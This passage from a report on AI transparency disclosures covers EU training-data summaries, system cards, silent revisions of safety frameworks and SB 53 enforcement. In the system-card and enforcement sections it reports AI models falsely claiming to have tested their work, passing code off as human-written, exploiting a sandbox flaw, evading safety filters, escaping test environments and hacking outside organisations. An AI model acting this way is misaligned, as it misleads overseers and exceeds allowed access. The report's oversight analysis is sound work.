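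The most consequential omission in August was the names of the websites that providers' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) had visited. The template has a field for the most relevant domain names. Even a smaller firm must disclose the top 5% of the domain names it crawled or 1,000 of them, whichever is lower, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The AI Accountability Lab found no provider that named the specific sites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments to train Claude, but Anthropic's summary contained no information on the domains it had crawled. The group also found that no summary mentioned data sources that were then the subject of lawsuits.

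Companies may have left out the domain names because a list could help the owners of crawled sites sue them, but the group did not establish the reason.

Other gaps were smaller but still mattered to people trying to enforce their rights. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they used. Each version holds pages from a different period, so a publisher cannot tell which of its articles the developer might have obtained. Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify their own crawler, and a website owner cannot easily block a crawler without knowing its name. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find, and the group found some only by accident.

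The Commission first used its new powers in late August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said it had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal requests. A missing form is easy to spot, and it is unclear from these first requests whether officials would also object to a form that lists kinds of website where it should name specific sites.

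### OpenAI's three summaries and its California statement

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are almost identical. Apart from the model's name and the dates of release and publication, the answers differ in substance only here:

| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
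|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| "Some data collected no later than" | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Web crawling period | 2018 to August 2025 | 2018 to December 2025 | March 2013 to May 2026 |
| OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |

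A company may train successive models on much the same data, so repeated text is not necessarily an evasion. But a reader cannot tell whether the data stayed the same or OpenAI reused the description even though the data had changed.

The most specific answers again raise the most questions, and a precise date can make such an answer look more informative than it is. OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, so it cannot have crawled the web in March 2013. The date may refer to pages that somebody else collected, but the summary contains no explanation. Another field requires the latest date on which the provider collected data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which leaves open whether it collected other data afterwards.

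For the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", but named no sites. The form also includes a question on whether OpenAI has made commercial licensing agreements with copyright owners. Every other yes-or-no question in the document has two boxes, but this one has a third, "Other", which OpenAI ticked. It explained that it enters into broad partnerships that may include access to non-public content. A "yes" might have helped copyright owners argue that AI developers need licences, but OpenAI did not give this as its reason.

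OpenAI disclosed some facts in the template that are missing from its California statement, which was written without a fixed form. It gave a size range for each type of data, identified some of the models that had generated its synthetic data, and named Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot, which website owners can block by name. The added detail fits the evidence from mortgage forms and bank notices that narrow questions draw out more information. The two laws also differ in their penalties, so the template may not be the only reason OpenAI disclosed more.

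Paired questions also prevented one misleading answer. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model. Alone, that answer could have reassured a ChatGPT user, just as a bank's "no" can reassure a customer whose data the bank shares under another policy. But the next question covers the provider's other products, and OpenAI answered "yes" to it, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

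OpenAI often gave generic answers in free-text fields, and the rules sometimes permit this. According to Pinsent Masons, providers need to list private third-party datasets that copyright owners have not commercially licensed only if the datasets are publicly known. Otherwise, providers can describe them "in a general manner". OpenAI wrote that the data covered "a diverse set of domains and contexts". A regulator could demand names in the domain field under the existing template, but would have to change the template to demand the names of these private datasets.

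### Hiring tools and health software

New York City's disclosure rule for hiring software has been in force longer. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that screen candidates with automated tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary with an "impact ratio" for each group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers cannot substitute boilerplate for this number, though they can still avoid publishing the summary at all.

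Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, decided it did not apply or used no such tool.

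In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. For these employers, *p* (the chance that an official notices a violation and acts on it) was low even when the violation was a missing document.

In December 2023, US health regulators finalised a rule requiring developers of certified health-record software to show its professional users 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. These included a tool's intended use, the make-up of its training data and the results of tests on outside data. The software had to indicate when certain test results were unavailable, so that a hospital would know what to ask for before relying on the tool. A stock sentence about rigorous testing would not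 provide that information. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

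## System cards and safety frameworks from the largest developers

OpenAI described its training data to California in fewer than 300 words, and a competitor could have used nearly all of them to describe its own data. Yet the largest developers also publish system cards, some of them hundreds of pages long. If these companies filled every document with boilerplate, most of the text in one model's card would reappear in the next model's card.

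### Two consecutive cards from Anthropic

Anthropic offers its most capable Claude model in two forms. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers version 5 of both, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers version 5.1. In July, the company also published a card for a separate model, Claude Opus 5.

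The introductory pages hardly changed between June and September. In both cards, Anthropic describes its training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. In September it reworded a few phrases and added that the new model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The two versions of the paragraph on crowd workers, who help to train and test the models, differ by one word and two commas, and have a similarity of 0.98 on the Jaccard measure that researchers use for company filings. Anthropic writes there that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair compensation, but it gives no pay rates. Most of this text could appear in a competitor's card if the names of Anthropic and its web crawler, ClaudeBot, were replaced.

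The test results are another matter:

| Subject | June (version 5) | September (version 5.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developer's intentions | Very low | Low |
| Replies to single harmful requests | Broadly similar to previous models | Undesirable somewhat more often than recent models |
| Misaligned behaviour in automated tests | About level with Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
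| Ability to help develop novel biological or chemical weapons | Below Anthropic's threshold, but a "much less clear" judgement than for earlier models | Below the threshold, with "some uncertainty" |

Several of these findings, and many of the details behind them, are unfavourable. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. An outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

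The June card has five examples of Claude falling short of human researchers. In one, Claude claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

No competitor could publish these findings unchanged, so the prediction that developers will fill their documents with boilerplate is wrong for test results, at least at Anthropic. The company also gives readers enough detail to dispute its conclusions. In a test of running an online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic published both the score and its reasoning, so a reader who finds this classification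 too generous can argue against it.

Selective disclosure is harder to rule out, because Anthropic chooses which tests to include each time. In June, the contents list had 50 headings for capability tests, covering areas such as coding, mathematics and reading charts. By September, 21 of those tests no longer had a heading, and six new tests had appeared. At least seven of the remaining tests were new versions, which makes scores harder to compare.

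Some safety headings also disappeared, including those for tests of whether the model lies about its identity and whether it refuses to help with AI safety research. The June list had four headings for work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but the September list has none.

Anthropic may still have run some of these tests and reported them under broader headings, such as "Additional external testing". Developers also retire tests on which most models score near the maximum. The September card is about a third shorter overall, so Anthropic may have wanted to save readers' time. But neither contents list has a heading for discontinued tests, so readers have to compare the lists line by line to notice a gap. Even then, they can't tell from the lists alone whether a test had become too easy or the new model had done badly on it.

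Anthropic is more open about corrections to a card it has already published. The June card begins with a list of them, including the removal of a single word. According to one entry, the executive summary first rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", and Anthropic changed this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. Ten weeks later, it raised the rating to "low" for the new model.

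OpenAI keeps a similar list. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it recorded that it had expanded the card's description of the limitations of its alignment tests. It added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Regular readers learn to skip the repeated parts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews each new card at length, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he warned that he would skim whatever had changed little since three earlier Claude cards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the card for Anthropic's November model, Mowshowitz (2026) headed one section "The Usual Model Training Summary" and in another heading accused the company of gaslighting readers about one of the risks it assessed. An expert can therefore find the new material in a long card and argue with it, though even Mowshowitz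 skipped parts of the 319-page June card.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 developers, which gives a broader view of the industry than two cards from one company. The index, the third edition of a yearly ranking, scores each company out of 100 on indicators covering the resources that went into its main model, the model itself and its use after release.

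Each indicator has notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it and an example of a good answer. One indicator requires companies to list the five main sources for each way they acquire data. A phrase like "publicly available information" would not satisfy it, so boilerplate earns less credit in the index than it would in a count of completed headings. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic. They also discussed the scores with companies and let them clarify their practices.

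The companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score across all 13 companies was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The researchers changed their methods in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and fall in scores may not reflect similar changes in transparency. In 2023, they used only information that was already public. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and each company that took part in both years disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, they rewrote many of the indicators, especially those on data, and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

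New entrants do not affect the scores of individual companies. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions could explain part of each fall, but not why Meta fell so much further than Amazon. The clearest evidence of a real decline is a company withholding facts it once published. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the top three.

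Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclosed a wide range of test results but said little about training data, computing power or how people used their models. They also found that outsiders often lacked the details to repeat a test, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may score well without being able to solve similar ones.

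The five large US developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest-ranked companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information before they buy. That would fit the earlier argument that lost sales can push a firm to give specific answers, but with so few companies, other explanations are possible.

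The researchers finalised the scores before October 2025, so the index cannot show how companies responded to SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

### Silent changes to safety frameworks

System cards report what a developer found when it tested a particular model. The developer's safety framework contains the promises those tests are supposed to fulfil, and the developer can rewrite it. Zhu therefore left system cards out of *Silent Revision* and studied only the frameworks and what each developer told readers about its revisions.

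Twelve developers published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and seven of them had released at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, including new ones. A commitment could be as firm as "we will" or as loose as "we may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
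- who must act
- how strongly it binds the developer
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a test result

The next step was to check whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about each change. The account could be a changelog, a blog post or a redline, which is a marked-up copy showing every edit. Three cases illustrate the possible results:

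| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Developer's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a model with "high" risk | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Stated the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Do so at least every twelve months | Mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
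| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access for testing | Use outside evaluators at OpenAI's discretion | Did not mention it | Silent |

Microsoft's entry is true, but a reader would not learn from it that the reviews could become half as frequent.

Zhu calculates the *silent revision rate* in two ways. Let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number that the developer partially announced and *S* the number it did not mention at all:

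strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Microsoft made 21 material changes in its 2026 revision. It announced three, partially announced five and did not announce the other 13. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 18/21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes Microsoft did not announce at all, is 13/21, or 62%.

Eight of the 12 pairs came with some account of the revision. Those eight contained 392 material changes, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. For about a third of the changes, the developer identified the right general area but did not say what had changed.

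The remaining four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. The rate measures gaps in such accounts, so it is undefined for xAI. The headline figure of 64% therefore excludes xAI's 88 material changes, even though xAI disclosed the least about its revisions.

Developers mostly loosened their commitments. Excluding new commitments, 75% of material changes weakened a promise, removed it, or moved it to another document. On the strict count, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned weakenings in some form about as often as strengthenings, but they left out the direction or substance of weakenings more often.

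The difference between 70% and 52% is less certain than it looks because it is based on only 54 strengthenings, with as few as two in some revisions. Zhu used a standard test that treats every change as independent, although changes in one revision share the same authors and changelog. Still, seven of the eight revisions showed the same pattern, so one company is unlikely to account for the whole result.

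Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about replacing version 2.2 of its framework with version 3.0, but that account left out 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict count. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was its largest. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out fewer changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish how strong the link is.

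Some revisions also replaced specific commitments with generic ones. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new definition refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", and DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had set a limit on how often its models could lie in a test called MASK. In June 2026, it replaced that limit with a general statement about whether risks are acceptable.

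Since January 2026, SB 53 has made large developers answerable for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to avoid precise promises. That could explain xAI's change but not DeepMind's, which came before the law took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference. SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications, but they can do so in general terms. Zhu proposes also requiring them to list every material change and its direction.

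### How far to trust the coding

Claude, a language model, first coded all 710 commitments behind these figures, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually. Three fresh runs of Claude differed from at least one of the resulting codes on 249 commitments, so Zhu re-examined those and had Claude code them again without access to the earlier answers.

The checks lowered the strict rate slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mainly because they moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The line between those categories depends on how specific a hint must be to count. Zhu's rules count a changelog entry about a named set of safeguards but not one about "refined processes".

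Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced those changes was about 0.6 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. But the models' strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were close to Zhu's 58%.

Zhu was the only person who coded any of the changes, and also wrote the rules for coding them. The models could all have misunderstood those rules in the same way, and their agreement would not reveal the error. Anthropic made all the models, and its own two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu published the texts and codes, so other researchers can repeat the work with human readers.

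The results also depend on the size of the unit counted. Splitting one promise into three raises the count of silent changes if the changelog describes all three in one vague line. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### The first year under SB 53

The large developers appear to be using their system cards as SB 53 transparency reports, as the law allows. In September, Anthropic added a paragraph to its card that names SB 53 and directs readers to a separate compliance framework. The card's introduction briefly covers several of the statute's basic items: Claude is multilingual and outputs only text, a usage policy lists the prohibited uses, and a support page provides a means of contact. Anthropic gave the same answers in its June card. These lines are among the least informative in either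 card, but the questions they answer are undemanding.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public complaint within weeks of the law taking effect. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

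OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that the model lacked that ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

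If OpenAI was right, its vague wording protected it, much as broad risk warnings protect listed companies in court. The dispute also shows that a developer can narrow a promise without editing its framework, by explaining in a system card what the promise meant. Zhu's silent revision rate would not record that change.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for GPT-5.6, its preview version and GPT-6 Astra contained none of these tiers.

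OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that policy does not include an assessment for loss of control. If so, the cards give a detailed and unfavourable rating for one risk but do not report on another, which OpenAI left out of its own policy.

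In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

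The complaints did not lead to a quick ruling on what SB 53 requires. In February, the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November, but the first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

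In its suit, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details of every incident. OpenAI responded that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state proves them, the case will show that a company can publish long, specific system cards and still mislead people about how it tests its models.

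### Publicity, rivalry and the law

System cards may be specific because developers want attention from customers, researchers and journalists. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, almost three years before SB 53 took effect. The cards also contain much that the statute does not require. Anthropic's cards include dozens of coding, science and office-work results, and its September card has about 27 pages on whether the model might have interests of its own.

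Competition gives developers a reason to publish scores that buyers can compare, including safety results when they are good. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more persuasive than a vague claim of safety would be.

The contrast within a single card supports this explanation, since the company, readers and date are the same throughout. Anthropic gives exact figures for its tests but stock sentences for its training data. This fits the earlier cost comparison, because test results attract buyers, while a list of crawled websites mainly helps copyright owners who might sue.

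Publicity explains the unfavourable findings less well. Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to tell customers that its new model was less honest under pressure. It may hope that a reputation for candour will make its favourable results more believable. It may also expect outsiders to find the problems anyway, since millions of people can test a released model. The law may be another reason. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a large developer that reports successful tests has reason to mention a serious failure too. Listed companies add bad news to their filings for a similar reason.

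Both of Anthropic's cards came out after the law took effect, so comparing them cannot separate these motives. A better test would compare cards from before and after January 2026, item by item, to see whether developers became more specific on subjects SB 53 covers than on those it leaves out.

Competition doesn't produce this openness everywhere. xAI competes with the same companies, yet it scored 14 on the transparency index and published no account of its framework revisions. Among the six companies assessed in all three editions of the index, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Publicity and rivalry are probably the main reasons the best cards are so long and detailed, but developers can stop publishing when those incentives weaken. SB 53 limits that choice for catastrophic risks. For the rest of a system card, including most capability tests, developers can still decide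 with each new model what to leave out.

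## How to detect a completed form that says nothing

However carefully people read a system card, they can't tell whether its developer left out a failed test. Someone who reruns the test might find out. Stock sentences are easier to spot because they are on the page, and a missing document is obvious to anyone who knows where it should be. Each way of complying without informing therefore needs its own check:

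| Problem | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-filing | A public register of models and their documents | Models that developers wrongly treat as exempt |
| Generic filling | Text measures and a matching test | Specific text that is false or useless |
| Selective disclosure | Reruns of tests, incident and court records, demands for internal records | Facts that nobody wrote down |
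| False disclosure | The same checks, plus random audits | False records, unless an insider speaks up |
| Silent revision | Archived versions and a marked-up comparison | Changes in practice that leave the text alone |

### Missing documents

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for EU training-content summaries with search engines and AI search tools, then went through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They still worried that they had missed some, because the law doesn't require the summaries to be published in a fixed place.

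A public register would have a row for each model, with either a link to its document or an empty cell. California's privacy agency has already taken action against data brokers that failed to join the state's register and pay the annual fee, according to Shen and colleagues. Officials in such a case have little to prove beyond the missing entry.

Knowing which models belong in the register is harder. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and outsiders can only estimate how much a model used. Employers in New York City decide for themselves whether the city's audit rule covers their hiring tools. A register could require a row for every commercial model, with a reason for any claimed exemption that officials could then challenge.

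An entry shows only that a document exists. Microsoft's Phi-4 file would have counted as filed. Blankvoort and colleagues gave it 87% for transparency on general matters such as layout and metadata, but 4% on public data sources and 0% on scraped data.

### Matching cards to models

The text measures that researchers developed for company filings can rank thousands of cards by stock phrases, specific details or similarity, but they can't show whether the details help anyone. A matching test comes closer to showing this because people have to use the cards.

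The organisers take ten comparable models and remove the names, links and logos from their cards. Readers receive the cards in random order, along with access to the models, and try to match each card to its model. Someone who guesses gets one match right on average, because each card has a one-in-ten chance, and they get four or more right only about 2% of the time.

The ten models should be of the same kind, size and period, because even a poor card would distinguish a speech recogniser from a chatbot. Readers should also see one field at a time. Otherwise, they could identify a card by its release date even if its section on limitations is empty. OpenAI's three nearly identical EU summaries would probably do badly in this test.

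Readers can also recognise a card for the wrong reasons. They can identify Inflection AI from its line about emotional intelligence, which contains no information about its data. Rewriting the answers in neutral language before the test would remove some of these clues. A flattering or false card could still pass if it fits the model's public reputation.

A failed match doesn't prove evasion either. Ten developers that all trained on the same public archive would give the same honest answer.

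### How much a single field can tell a reader

Some fields reveal little even if every developer answers honestly. Information theory puts a number on this. Suppose a field has two possible answers and a share *p* of developers give one of them. On average, an answer can give a reader at most this many bits of information:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If developers split evenly, *H* is 1 bit. If 90% give the same answer, it is less than half that:

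−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47 bits

If 99% give the same answer, the limit is 0.08 bits. Careless or false answers reduce the information further.

A reader could tell ten models apart using four fields that each split the models evenly. If every field splits them nine to one, the reader would need nine fields, because each singles out only one model, and it would have to be a different model each time.

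A question whose answers carry little information on average can still be worth asking. In the 90% example, the rare answer carries 3.3 bits and the common one 0.15. If nine in ten developers report that their model passed a safety test, the question is still useful because it identifies the one that doesn't. California's question about copyrighted data is harder to defend, because almost every answer is yes. Asking which copyrighted collections each developer licensed would distinguish developers better.

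A regulator could run this calculation on the first year's answers and rewrite the weakest questions. For free-text fields, someone would first have to group the answers by meaning, because ten versions of the same empty sentence would otherwise count as ten different answers.

### Cheap, specific-sounding text

A change of wording in company filings can be a warning partly because rewriting takes effort. But a language model can reword a stock paragraph for every product and every year with almost no effort, which lowers the similarity scores without adding any facts.

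It can also raise the specificity scores. An invented example is "In March 2026 our Data Quality Group in Dublin reviewed 40 categories of source material." By the method that Hope and colleagues used on risk factors, its 15 words contain a date, an organisation and a place. That is 20 items per 100 words, about four times the average for real risk factors. But readers learn nothing about what is in the data or what the group found.

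A developer that only had to pass an automated check could produce pages of such text. Some of it might be unintentionally false, since language models that write model cards already get facts wrong.

Checkers therefore have to examine the facts as well as the wording. They can break a document into claims and ask what record would prove each one. For the sentence about Dublin, they would ask for the group's report. Language models can help sort the claims, as Claude did for Zhu, but people need to check the results.

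### Reruns, outside records and random audits

Anyone with access to a model can rerun the public tests in its card if the card lists the test version and settings, but many cards don't. A different score may also have an innocent cause, such as an update to the model.

To detect selective disclosure, a tester should run more than the reported tests. The tester should add those that competitors reported and this developer did not, and those that appeared in the developer's previous card but not in the new one. If Anthropic's September model did as well as its predecessor on the public tests whose headings were dropped from the card, a harmless explanation would be more likely.

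Incident reports and court records contain facts that the developer did not choose to publish, so a reader can check a completed form against them. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin did this when they compared training-content summaries with lawsuits over data. The method covers only problems that somebody has discovered, and a plaintiff's allegation may be wrong.

Random audits also reach developers that nobody suspects. If an auditor checks 29 randomly chosen statements from a large set and finds none false, the true share of false statements is probably below 10%. If 10% were false, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none. The FDA's random tests of food labels gave this kind of estimate of overall accuracy.

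Audits can also change what developers write. In the earlier cost comparison, a specific answer added $200,000 in expected liability. If the fine for a generic answer is $15 million, the specific answer becomes cheaper once the chance of being fined exceeds about 1.3%. An office that audited one file in 50 and recognised 70% of the generic answers would bring that chance to 1.4%, but only if it imposed the full fine every time.

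Developers benefit much less from vague writing when officials can demand their records. If a developer writes that it filters illegal content with "a variety of techniques", an official can ask for the code and the logs. The developer then has to give the official the details it kept from the public, although there will be no records of tests that nobody ran.

### Which training-data claims outsiders can test

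Shen and colleagues compared claims about training data with the means of checking them. Some leave traces in the model, while others leave none:

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain no personal information | Whether the model reveals a particular person's details | Whether it learned details that it does not reveal |
| The developer removed test questions | Whether the model behaves as if it has seen them | Whether the removal was complete |
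| The developer did not train on a competitor's output | Whether traces remain of a watermark, if the competitor used one | Whether it used unmarked output |
| The developer licensed all its data | Whether copyright owners complain | Whether other owners have not noticed |
| The data fall within a stated size range | Almost nothing | The actual size |
| Data workers received fair pay | Nothing from the model; workers can complain | What workers who stay silent earned |

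One question about a list of training sources is whether the developer used everything on it. Testers can investigate this by comparing the probability the model assigns to passages from a listed source with the probability it assigns to similar passages from outside the training data.

It is much harder to tell whether the list is complete. A tester has to guess what the developer left out before testing for it, and a negative result for one book reveals little about the next. Sources also overlap, so even strong evidence that the model was trained on the text of a news article doesn't show whether the developer got it from the newspaper's website, a public archive or a long quotation on a forum.

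A model's word-for-word copy of a text also doesn't prove that the developer used that text in training. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models completed passages verbatim by combining fragments from elsewhere, even though the passages were not in their training data.

Inspectors with access to training data can still miss unauthorised use of a text. A US court allowed copyright owners to inspect a developer's training data for such use. An inspector who searches for exact runs of words will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with enough typing errors. If a rule defined "use" by exact matches, a developer could alter the text and report that it was absent.

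Shen and colleagues suggest research on tests that still work despite such alterations, on planted markers called canaries, and on cryptographic proofs of what data a developer used. Until these methods are reliable, complaints from data suppliers and workers will remain among the few ways to discover an omission.

### Keeping old versions

Silent revision is the easiest problem to detect mechanically. An outside archive saves each version of a safety framework, and ordinary software marks every insertion and deletion. The archive should not depend on the developer, which could remove the old text or replace it without changing the version number. For this reason, Blankvoort and colleagues saved a copy of every summary they graded, although Hugging Face's interactive web page was hard to export.

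A marked-up comparison shows every edit, important or trivial. Someone still has to decide which edits weaken a promise and whether the developer's own account mentioned them. In Zhu's study, the second judgement was less reliable than the first.

The comparison also misses changes made outside the document, as when OpenAI used a system card to explain what its framework meant. To catch these, an archive would also need to hold system cards and public statements, and a reader would have to compare them with the framework.

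### The EU's information requests

The EU's AI Office is in the strongest position to check facts. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not so simple. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

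Besides its copyright questions, the Commission asked some developers of advanced models about safety and security. Euractiv reported that the questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine.

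*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an October Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions concerned OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

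By November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Questions about counts and places are hard to answer with stock sentences. But the Commission asked them after the incidents were already public, so they do not show that the office would find a problem nobody had reported.

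The office has opened other channels that could help, including a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for firms that build on models to report problems. A panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June, can also alert the Commission to a risk and trigger its investigative powers. A third of the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider.

Some campaigners think the EU still relies too much on what developers say about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' computing power figures and test results.

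### California's auditor laws

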